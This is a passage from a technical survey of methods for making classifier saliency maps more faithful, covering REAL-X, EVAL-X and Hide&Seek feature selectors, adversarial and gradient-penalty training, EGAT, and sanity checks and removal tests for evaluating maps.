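The predictor can learn a code only by training on the selector's masks. REAL-X, also by Jethani and colleagues, prevents this by giving the two networks different tasks. The predictor trains on masks that keep each feature with probability ½, regardless of the input:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid m(x,r))\big].$$

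A random mask contains no information about the class, so a predictor trained on randomly masked inputs can learn only from the visible values. The selector still maximizes the usual objective, but the predictor's weights don't adapt to the selector's choices. Training the predictor first and updating both networks side by side give similar results, as long as the predictor never trains on those choices. Random masking also teaches the predictor to handle missing features, as masked fine-tuning does.

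EVAL-X uses the same idea to check other methods. It trains a separate predictor on random masks and measures its accuracy on the features that a selector kept. Retraining a network on the selector's masks wouldn't be a good check, because the new network could learn the code as well. On MNIST, EVAL-X separated methods that looked nearly equal:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
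|---|---|---|
| Network with all 784 pixels | 97.8% | – |
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X (control) | 92.8% | 56.9% |

The most accurate selector-predictor pair made the least informative selections, which were no better than guessing. BASE-X computes gradients the same way as REAL-X but trains its predictor jointly with its selector, so the 30-point difference between them under EVAL-X is good evidence that training the predictor separately helps.

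All four pairs were less accurate than the network given all the pixels. The size of the drop is not very informative, though, because Jethani and colleagues chose the sparsest setting of each method that stayed within 5% of that network's accuracy. A weaker penalty would probably have kept more pixels and made the drop smaller.

The artificial data show how well each method recovers the features that generated the class. The figures below are averages over the three datasets with a switch feature:

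| Method | Switch feature included | Relevant features found | Selected features that were irrelevant | Accuracy, own predictor | Accuracy, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 96.2% | 6.5% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| INVASE | 42.0% | 82.4% | 1.8% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| BASE-X | 28.9% | 81.3% | 1.3% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| L2X | 39.0% | 80.2% | 20.4% | 71.4% | 71.8% |

INVASE was the most accurate method with its own predictor even though it omitted the switch feature more than half the time, so choosing a method by accuracy would have led to a worse map. The differences in accuracy are small here because the class is noisy and the other features still carry most of the information.

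Jethani and colleagues also tested the methods on detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. A network given the whole image was 78.0% accurate, compared with 75.0% for L2X and 74.3% for BASE-X. Under EVAL-X, L2X fell to 54.0% and BASE-X to 51.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. REAL-X had the best EVAL-X results, but its predictor is trained the same way as EVAL-X, so this comparison favours it. As a more independent check, two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they showed enough to make the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, well ahead of BASE-X at 2.29 and L2X at 3.57.

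### What random masks leave open

A predictor trained on random masks has to handle any subset of the features. Eleven features have only 2,048 subsets, and Jethani and colleagues trained a separate network for each one to check EVAL-X. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than these networks but ranked the methods similarly, with REAL-X first on all three datasets.

MNIST is much harder because a random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels, with a standard deviation of 14, so the predictor practically never trains on an image with only 50 pixels visible. Ellinson and colleagues suspect that this is why REAL-X predicts less well when it keeps few features. EVAL-X's score of 11.4% for L2X also comes from a kind of input that its predictor was never trained on. The verdict on L2X doesn't depend on that score, since one pixel can't identify ten digits, but selections that keep more pixels might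 deserve better scores than they got. The masked fine-tuning of RoBERTa avoided this mismatch between training and evaluation by varying the masking rate from 0 to 1.

REAL-X itself lost seven points under EVAL-X on MNIST, although both predictors were trained on random masks. The selector was trained against REAL-X's own predictor and had probably learned to exploit some errors that the EVAL-X predictor didn't share.

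A selector can also pass on an answer more subtly, by keeping only the real evidence that supports a conclusion it has already reached. Suppose every image contains both feature A, which alone makes "dog" 60% likely, and feature B, which alone makes "cat" 60% likely. A selector that has recognized the animal from the whole image can keep only A for every dog and only B for every cat. EVAL-X's predictor, which is trained on random masks, would then be 100% accurate but never more than 60% confident, so its predicted probabilities are worth checking too.

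Senetaire and colleagues found a different weakness in REAL-X. It replaces every masked feature with the same constant, so the predictor has to respond to that constant completely differently from neighbouring values, and neural networks have difficulty learning such jumps. Jethani and colleagues recommend a constant outside the normal range of the data but used zero in their experiments. On one of the artificial datasets, Senetaire and colleagues found that constants far outside the range made both the selections and the accuracy much worse.

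Another approach filled in the unselected features with random values that were plausible given the selected ones. One test placed an MNIST digit beside a picture of clothing, with the digit as the label, so selecting any clothing pixel was a mistake. At a realistic selection rate of about 10% of the pixels, random filling led to fewer mistakes than either a jointly trained predictor or a REAL-X-style predictor that used zeros. Its accuracy was similar to the 97% of an ordinary classifier that received every pixel. In a test of whether faces were smiling, the selections concentrated around the mouth, and accuracy was again similar to an ordinary classifier's (92%).

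### Mixing features with random values

Hide&Seek, the method of Ellinson and colleagues, also uses random values but returns to joint training. Its selector, Hide, gives each feature a mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1. Its predictor, Seek, receives a mixture of the feature and a random draw $\hat{x}_j$ from that feature's values in the training data:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1 - m_j)\,\hat{x}_j.$$

If a feature is 2.0, the draw is −0.4 and the mask value is 0.75, Seek receives 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 1.4. The mixture changes smoothly with $m_j$, so backpropagation works without a special method for discrete choices. The loss is the cross-entropy plus $\lambda_t$ times the average mask value. Features with a mask value above 0.5 count as selected.

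Random draws make a code much harder to learn than zeros do, because they give masked features ordinary values instead of a single unusual one that the predictor can recognize. The predictor could still detect a replacement that conflicts with related features, for instance if a house with ten bedrooms appeared to have two rooms. Ellinson and colleagues therefore repeated the artificial tests with correlated features. Even at a correlation of 0.9, Hide&Seek selected the switch feature for 99.4% of inputs.

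The paper argues that leakage would be impossible with all-or-nothing masks and replacement values drawn to fit the kept features. That argument treats the set of kept features as fixed, but the selector chooses it based on the input. Suppose a feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability and is unrelated to the others, and the selector masks it only when it is +1. If masked values were replaced with zeros, the predictor could recover the original value every time. With random replacement, the predictor receives −1 three quarters of the time instead of half the time, and a +1 can come only from an original +1, so some information still leaks. The amount is small, since the best guess about the original value is right 75% of the time, no better than if the selector had kept the feature in a random half of the inputs.

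The other change is to the timing of the penalty. A strong penalty at the start can make the selector discard features before the predictor has learned to use them. Hide&Seek therefore raises the weight over $T$ passes through the data:

$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max}.$$

Halfway through training, the weight is a quarter of its final value. On the six artificial datasets, this schedule gave an average AUC of 0.83 for predicting the class and an F1 score of 97.3 for finding the right features. When the weight rose in proportion to time instead, the scores were 0.79 and 82.9. With a square-root schedule, which applies most of the penalty early, they fell to 0.68 and 44.5. Accuracy and the map improved together here because both got worse when the selector dropped useful features too soon.

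Ellinson and colleagues compared the methods on the same three kinds of switch data that Jethani and colleagues had used. Each cell gives the share of relevant features found, followed by the share of selected features that were irrelevant (medians of 20 runs):

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 99% / 4% | 97% / 3% | 98% / 4% | 5 seconds |
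| REAL-X | 98% / 15% | 88% / 9% | 91% / 4% | 1 min 16 s |
| INVASE | 90% / 4% | 83% / 1% | 90% / 9% | 1 h 19 min |
| L2X | 44% / 65% | 53% / 57% | 53% / 47% | 3 seconds |

L2X did far worse here than in the earlier study, where it found about 80% of the relevant features. Jethani and colleagues had trained it for longer and tuned $k$, and its three-second running time here suggests it had not finished learning. With a million training examples instead of 10,000, it found 83 to 91%. The ranking of the other methods also depends on the data. When the researchers added 89 irrelevant features, a single Hide&Seek model lost narrowly to REAL-X on the first dataset and clearly to INVASE on the third.

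Hide&Seek is harder to compare with an ordinary classifier. In predicting which of 30,000 credit card customers would default, it had an AUC of 0.770, compared with 0.771 for INVASE and 0.756 for REAL-X, but the researchers didn't train a classifier on all the features. The closest comparison is on telling handwritten 3s from 8s, where Hide&Seek, INVASE, REAL-X and two separate classifiers that used the whole image all reached at least 99.1% accuracy. Selection therefore reduced accuracy very little on this easy task, which left almost no room for a gain.

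One result hints that selection can help prediction. On the artificial datasets, Hide&Seek's AUC rose at first as a stronger penalty made it keep fewer features. At least six of the eleven features in those datasets are noise for any given input, so discarding them leaves the predictor less noise to overfit. But on the same data, REAL-X had its highest AUC when it kept the most features.

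## Training for robust and smooth gradients

A selector removes features from the input, but other methods keep the whole input and train the network to respond less sharply to small changes in it. This directly affects the saliency map, because an input gradient measures how sharply the output responds to each pixel. Most of these methods need no human annotations, but many lower accuracy on ordinary test images.

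### Why ordinary gradients look noisy

Ordinary training penalizes errors in a network's outputs but doesn't directly constrain its slopes, so a network can have almost the right values everywhere while its slopes vary wildly. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, so replacing $x$ with $f(x)$ would hardly affect a classifier's accuracy. But the derivative of $f$, $1 + 10\cos(1000x)$, falls from 11 to −9 when $x$ moves by about 0.003. A gradient map would show the feature as strongly positive at one point and strongly negative at another nearby. Ismail and colleagues tried to reduce such fluctuations by masking.

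*A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients* (Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes noisy gradients in image classifiers to ReLUs and to the layers that shrink the feature maps. A ReLU passes a gradient on or blocks it completely, depending on the sign of its input, so a tiny change to the image can switch whole paths through the network on or off.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a limit on how fast the map can change. For a single unit $f(x) = H(w^T x)$, where $H$ is a smooth function,

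$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\; \|w\|^2\, \|x' - x\|.$$

The map is therefore stable if the function bends little and the weights are small. The bound doesn't apply to ReLUs, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, but it suggests a goal for training.

### Gradient penalties and adversarial training

The oldest remedy is Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on large input gradients:

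$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Double backpropagation trains a network with a penalty on its input gradient. The name comes from its two backward passes, one to compute the input gradient and another to compute how the weights affect it. Later researchers used such penalties to limit overfitting, cope with wrong labels and resist adversarial attacks, which are changes to an input, often too small for people to notice, that make a network misclassify it.

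Adversarial training tackles these attacks directly by minimizing the loss on the worst small change to each input:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$, and repeats, often 10 to 40 times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$.

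The two objectives are closely related. For a small change, the loss rises by about $\delta^T \nabla_x\mathcal{L}$. If every pixel can move by up to $\varepsilon$, which is called an $L_\infty$ limit, the worst change moves each one by the full amount in its harmful direction:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \delta^T \nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_1.$$

Adversarial training then acts roughly like a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients. If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change (an $L_2$ limit), the penalty is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\|_2$.

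A linear classifier shows why this choice matters. Its score is $w^T x$ and its gradient is $w$, so the worst attack lowers the correct class's score by exactly $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ or $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. Suppose there are two equally common classes. The first feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other, the second averages +1 and −1, and both have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. Weights of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both give the correct class an average score of 2. Their accuracies are as follows:

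| Weights | No attack | $L_\infty$ attack, $\varepsilon = 1$ | $L_2$ attack, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 97.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 98.7% | 81.4% | 89.2% |

Without an attack, using both features is more accurate because some of the noise cancels out. The $L_\infty$ attack can shift the second feature by 1, which removes the average difference between the classes in that feature. The best linear classifier against this attack gives that feature zero weight, so its map has a single nonzero entry and its accuracy on clean data is one point lower. The $L_2$ attack must split its perturbation between the features, and the best classifier against it uses both.

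Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training. They let the dataset and the network grow while $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate. In the limit, training selects a classifier from those with the lowest possible expected loss. For $L_\infty$ attacks, it selects the one with the smallest sum of the average $L_1$ norm of its gradient and a measure of its complexity. Sparsity doesn't make the classifier worse in this limit, because the sum only affects the choice between equally good classifiers. It does in the linear example because $\varepsilon$ is large compared with the features.

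The researchers illustrated the tie-breaking with points in a plane whose labels were set by coin flips inside a central square, so no boundary there was better than another. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary that followed the noise. Training against $L_\infty$ attacks produced one largely parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one nonzero entry, and training against $L_2$ attacks produced a roughly diagonal one.

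### The cost on clean images

Early research found that adversarial training made gradients easier to read but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) found this trade-off on CIFAR-10 and argued that the gradients look better because adversarial training keeps them closer to the patterns of real images. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) found similarly clearer gradients in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet against $L_2$ attacks, so a map doesn't have to be sparse to look clearer. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trained networks against attacks on the saliency map itself. This had little effect on accuracy, but the paper tested it only on MNIST, where nearly every network does well.

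How much accuracy drops on clean images depends on $\varepsilon$. In tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Lunk and colleagues found that networks trained with a small $\varepsilon$ were about as accurate as ordinary ones and already had sparser gradients. A larger $\varepsilon$ made the networks more accurate under attack but less accurate on clean images. As the theory predicts, training against $L_2$ attacks did not increase sparsity on CIFAR-10.

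Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, turned the link between attack and penalty into a way of designing maps. They subtract a charge $h(\delta)$ for the perturbation inside the maximum, which to first order gives

$$\max_\delta \big\{\mathcal{L} + \delta^T\nabla_x\mathcal{L} - h(\delta)\big\} = \mathcal{L} + h^*(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}), \qquad h^*(z) = \max_\delta \big\{\delta^T z - h(\delta)\big\}.$$

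To get a particular penalty $h^*$ on the gradient, one can work out which penalty on the perturbation $\delta$ produces it. For example, penalizing the perturbation by $\|\delta\|_2^2/4\varepsilon$ gives a gradient penalty of $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_2^2$, which has the same form as the double backpropagation penalty. Limiting the perturbation within each patch of the image penalizes the gradient over whole patches and favours connected regions.

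They trained an EfficientNet on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes and 3,925 test images. The Gini index measures how sparse a saliency map is, from 0% if all pixels are equally salient to 100% if one pixel has all the saliency.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.04% | 46.53% |
| $L_\infty$ limit, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 90.46% | 56.73% |
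| $L_\infty$ limit, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | 84.13% | 62.04% |
| $L_\infty$ limit, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ | 78.85% | 65.53% |

The weakest setting was the only one of twelve that beat ordinary training, by 1.4 points, or about 56 more images classified correctly. The three patch-based settings scored 83.8 to 87.6%, and six that combined the $L_1$ and squared $L_2$ penalties scored 84.5 to 87.7%. Gong and colleagues describe the drops as zero or minor, which is hard to reconcile with a ten-point loss at the strongest $L_\infty$ setting.

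Two comparisons suggest that the adversarial attack itself matters. Adding random noise to the training images made the maps less speckled, but they still looked much worse than those from adversarial training. Adding the gradient penalty directly to the loss did not produce structured maps. In theory, the penalty should have much the same effect as the attack, so the researchers attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimizing the penalty.

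Their framework can also use human input. When they weighted the perturbation with maps of where bird experts had looked, the overlap between the most salient 5% of pixels and the experts' gaze rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, but accuracy on 200 bird species fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

### Copying a cleaner gradient

Torres Figueroa and colleagues gave the gradient a target instead of making it smaller. Guided backpropagation is a post-hoc method that discards negative values whenever the backward pass goes through a ReLU, which gives sharper pictures. The added loss rewards the ordinary gradient $\delta$ for pointing in the same direction as the guided one, $\delta_G$:

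$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\,\frac{\langle \delta, \delta_G\rangle}{\|\delta\|_2\,\|\delta_G\|_2}.$$

Training treats $\delta_G$ as a fixed target for each step, so it adjusts only the ordinary gradient to match it. Each step takes five passes through the network instead of two.

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy fell from 73.42% to 72.86% for a ResNet-18 but rose from 59.43% to 62.36% for a MobileNet-V2, a more compact network. The MobileNet's gain is large for a test set of 10,000 images, but it started 14 points behind the ResNet and may not have been well tuned. The results don't include how much accuracy varied between training runs. Four of five removal-style measures of the saliency maps improved on both networks for most of the post-hoc methods tested, and the fifth usually got slightly worse.

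Guided backpropagation is also a questionable training target. Gong and colleagues point out that earlier checks found its maps can be insensitive to the network they are supposed to explain. A network that learns to imitate these maps may get cleaner gradients without relying on better features.

### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a change to the architecture. After the network's first block, they blur each feature map $A$ with a small Gaussian filter $G$, mix the blurred maps with learned weights, and add the result to the original:

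$$A' = A + \text{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(G(A)\big).$$

The blur removes rapid variation from one location to the next, which should make the gradient less jumpy, and the unblurred copy preserves fine detail for the classifier. They compared networks with ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training plus smoothing:

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
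| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Adversarial, with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% |
| ImageNette | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% |
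| ImageNette | Adversarial, with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 10 points on the first two datasets and by 25 on ImageNette. Smoothing recovered less than half a point on the first two and lost another four on ImageNette. On the first two datasets, training allowed each pixel to change by up to a tenth of the brightness range, about three times the size of the attacks that Lunk and colleagues used for testing. On ImageNette the limit was only 1/255 of the range, so the large loss there is surprising. Most attacks on the ImageNette network also succeeded, so the training may have gone badly.

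The maps became sparser, with the Gini index of the input gradient rising from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10. They also changed less when the researchers added random noise to the image, and smoothing made them steadier still. But another measure, relative output stability, got worse. It divides the relative change in the map by the change in the raw class scores, and takes the worst case over small perturbations that leave the predicted class the same. Lower values are better:

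| Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Gaussian smoothing reversed most of the damage on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but almost none on CIFAR-10. With a median filter, the input-gradient scores on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette were better than the ordinary network's (10.01 and 2.55), but the filter made integrated gradients less stable on Fashion-MNIST.

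The apparent damage comes partly from dividing the change in the map by the change in the scores. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its scores by 0.5, a ratio of 0.4. After adversarial training, the same perturbation might change the map by 10% and the scores by 0.1. The ratio would rise to 1.0, a worse result, even though the map had become more stable. Some of this effect is likely because adversarial training is designed to make the outputs change less.

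In a study, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Ratings of trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14. When shown all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map the most comprehensible. The smoothed networks were about 10 points less accurate than the ordinary ones on these datasets, so participants placed more trust in the less accurate classifiers.

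### Masks and attacks together on chest X-rays

Robust gradients might help with shifted data if adversarial training also discourages networks from using faint spurious cues. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on X-rays, where traces of the equipment can be such a cue. The method follows saliency guided training but also attacks the masked copy before the loss compares the network's outputs on the copy and the original.

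They trained a ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 on a dataset of 6,334 scans and tested it on held-out scans and on images from other sources:

| Training | AUC, matched | AUC, shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial, no masking | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Adversarial, 5% masked | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial, 10% masked | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Adversarial, 15% masked | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial, 20% masked | 0.81 | 0.80 |

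Adversarial training alone accounts for most of the gain on shifted data. Masking mainly recovers the performance that adversarial training loses on matched data. Scores on shifted data go up and down as the masked share increases, so differences of a few hundredths may be chance. Li and colleagues favour 10% masking because it had the best average over the two test sets, but choosing it by its test results gives that row an advantage in the comparison.

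They also acknowledge that the shifted test was easier, because its negative cases were healthy people, while those in the training dataset could have other lung diseases. The shifted test's positive and negative images also came from different sources, so equipment marks could have raised or lowered the scores. A higher score on shifted than on matched data is therefore poor evidence that a network has stopped using such marks, but comparing methods on the same images is still useful.

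### Adding a guide map

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add a target for the map. Their method, EGAT, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + 0.2\,\big\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_{\text{adv}})\big\|_2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}} = \text{BCE}\big(\Phi(x), M(x)\big).$$

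Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image, $\Phi$ is the Grad-CAM map of either the attacked or the original image, and $M$ is the guide map. The first term keeps the prediction and the map steady under attack. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$, trains the network on blends of two images from the same class and favours small maps.

The guide map is a greyscale copy of the image, which avoids the need for human marks. Edges and contrast often coincide with objects, but this target also assigns more relevance to bright pixels than to dark ones, so a white wall counts for more than the black dog in front of it.

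The researchers offer a theoretical reason to expect gains on shifted data. If only the background changes, by $\Delta$, then

$$\|f(x_{\text{test}}) - f(x_{\text{train}})\| \le \|\nabla_{\text{bg}} f(x_{\text{train}})\|\,\|\Delta\| + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how fast the gradient changes. A small background gradient and a smooth map both tighten the bound. But a new background is a large change. If the values in a 224 × 224 colour image change by 0.2 on average, $\|\Delta\|^2/2$ is at least 3,000, and the bound is useless unless $\kappa$ is tiny. The argument also concerns input gradients, whereas EGAT trains Grad-CAM maps.

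The experiments used a ResNet-50 on four collections of everyday photographs and on wildlife pictures from cameras at four locations. Attacks could change pixels by up to 2% of the brightness range.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, EGAT | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 38.5% | 98.2% |
| LabelMe | 76.2% | 78.7% | 4.2% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 81.3% | 83.6% | 7.0% | 52.2% |
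| VOC2007 | 84.9% | 86.7% | 13.0% | 45.2% |
| Camera location 38 | 86.0% | 85.2% | 9.8% | 54.5% |
| Camera location 43 | 80.4% | 81.7% | 16.4% | 48.3% |
| Camera location 46 | 79.1% | 78.7% | 3.6% | 42.4% |
| Camera location 100 | 92.3% | 91.2% | 12.1% | 55.3% |

Clean accuracy rose on all four photograph collections and fell slightly at three of the four camera locations. Removing parts of the loss helps to explain this. Without the adversarial term, clean accuracy on the seven datasets other than Caltech101 was always higher than with ordinary training, and higher than EGAT's on six. The adversarial term therefore lowered clean accuracy, and the rest of the loss more than made up for it on the photographs. That gain could come from the guide map or from the blended images, which can act as a regularizer by themselves, and the experiments don't separate the two. Under attack, accuracy without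 the guide map was the same as EGAT's or higher on six of the eight datasets.

To measure accuracy on shifted data, the researchers trained on one photograph collection and tested on the other three. Accuracy over the twelve combinations averaged 65.9% with EGAT and 61.5% with ordinary training, and EGAT was more accurate in eleven of them. A plain gradient penalty averaged 63.5%. But on matched data, the same penalty cut accuracy from 79.1% to 45.6% at one camera location and from 92.3% to 75.3% at another, perhaps because it was too strong there.

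EGAT's lead over two other methods, DRE and SGDrop, is less certain because their results appear to include a copying error. Each method has three pairs of results that are identical to two decimal places when the training and test datasets are swapped, such as 34.75% both from Caltech101 to SUN09 and from SUN09 to Caltech101.

The researchers then varied the saliency method and the guide map. The paper labels these networks as trained on VOC2007, but the figures match the ones trained on Caltech101:

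| Version of EGAT | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, greyscale guide | 38.15% | 39.04% | 46.59% |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 40.51% | 44.50% | 50.20% |
| Integrated gradients | 35.79% | 42.44% | 50.94% |
| Finer-CAM (a variant of CAM) | 38.49% | 44.44% | 45.16% |
| Grad-CAM, guide with slight noise | 38.02% | 38.58% | 46.55% |
| Grad-CAM, guide with heavy noise | 36.86% | 37.42% | 40.96% |
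| Grad-CAM, human guide | 40.19% | 45.44% | 56.80% |
| Ordinary training | 28.11% | 34.66% | 48.01% |

Human guides gave the best results on SUN09 and VOC2007, beating the greyscale guide by 10 points on VOC2007. On SUN09, switching from Grad-CAM to SmoothGrad helped almost as much, without any human marks. On LabelMe, EGAT still did much better than ordinary training when its guide was heavily corrupted, so most of its gain there doesn't depend on marking the right pixels. The random regions in visual question answering gave a similar result. On VOC2007, however, EGAT with the corrupted guide did 7 points worse than ordinary training. On matched Caltech101 images, all of these changes affected accuracy by less than half a point.

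## Testing whether trained maps describe the classifier better

EGAT's accuracy on matched images hardly depended on its guide map, so accuracy can't show whether training has produced a better map. Appearance isn't reliable either. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular saliency maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. Anyone who expects a network to recognize a bird by its outline will find an edge map convincing.

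### Scrambling the network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the map at each stage with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

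Input gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which Torres Figueroa and colleagues used as a training target, gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had been randomized, but the rank correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero almost immediately. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, the black background of an MNIST digit scores zero for any network.

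The results also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation passed the sanity checks as well as the plain gradient did. When a picture has only one object, a map that highlights it will look much the same whatever the network has learned.

Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a trained map describes the classifier. If training makes a Grad-CAM map resemble a greyscale copy of the image, as in EGAT, randomizing the weights would destroy the resemblance. The map would then pass, even if the resemblance came entirely from the training target and had little to do with how the network classifies. Training the network on shuffled labels with the same map loss would be more informative. If the maps came out the same, the map loss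 must have produced them without the real labels.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Randomization tests can rule out a saliency method, but they don't check whether the highlighted pixels affect a particular prediction. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two removal tests that do. The deletion test replaces pixels from most to least salient and records the probability of the predicted class. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. With probabilities $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_S$ after each of $S$ equal steps, the score is the area under the curve:

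$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{p_{s-1}+p_s}{2}.$$

A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Take an image divided into four patches and two maps of the same network that rank the patches differently:

| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 |

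Both curves start at 0.90 and end at 0.10 because the network and the image are the same. Map A scores better because the patch it ranks first has the largest effect on the network's output.

Evaluating a training method requires comparing two networks, which is harder. Suppose a second network depends on the same patches in the same order but gives the class a probability of 0.50 on a blank image, so that each drop is half as large. With map A, its deletion curve is 0.90, 0.65, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50, and its score is 0.60, twice the first network's and therefore worse. But its insertion score would look better. If the first network's insertion curve is 0.10, 0.50, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, its score is 0.66, and the second network's is 0.78. The map and the ranking of the patches are the same for both networks, so the scores differ only because the networks respond differently to a blank image.

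The tests can also rank maps of a single network differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a small region, while insertion favours more spread-out maps, which restore more of the secondary evidence. A training method that concentrates saliency may therefore do well on deletion and badly on insertion.

### What replaces the missing pixels

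Every removal test must replace the removed pixels with something, and the classifier can treat the replacement as evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may classify an oval region restored on a plain canvas as a balloon. They therefore start the insertion test from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

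Ismail and colleagues showed how much this choice matters. Using an ordinary MNIST network, they removed the most salient pixels and plotted the drop in accuracy in three ways. They replaced the pixels with black, replaced them with the average pixel value, or used the average value and retrained the network. The same saliency maps produced three different curves.

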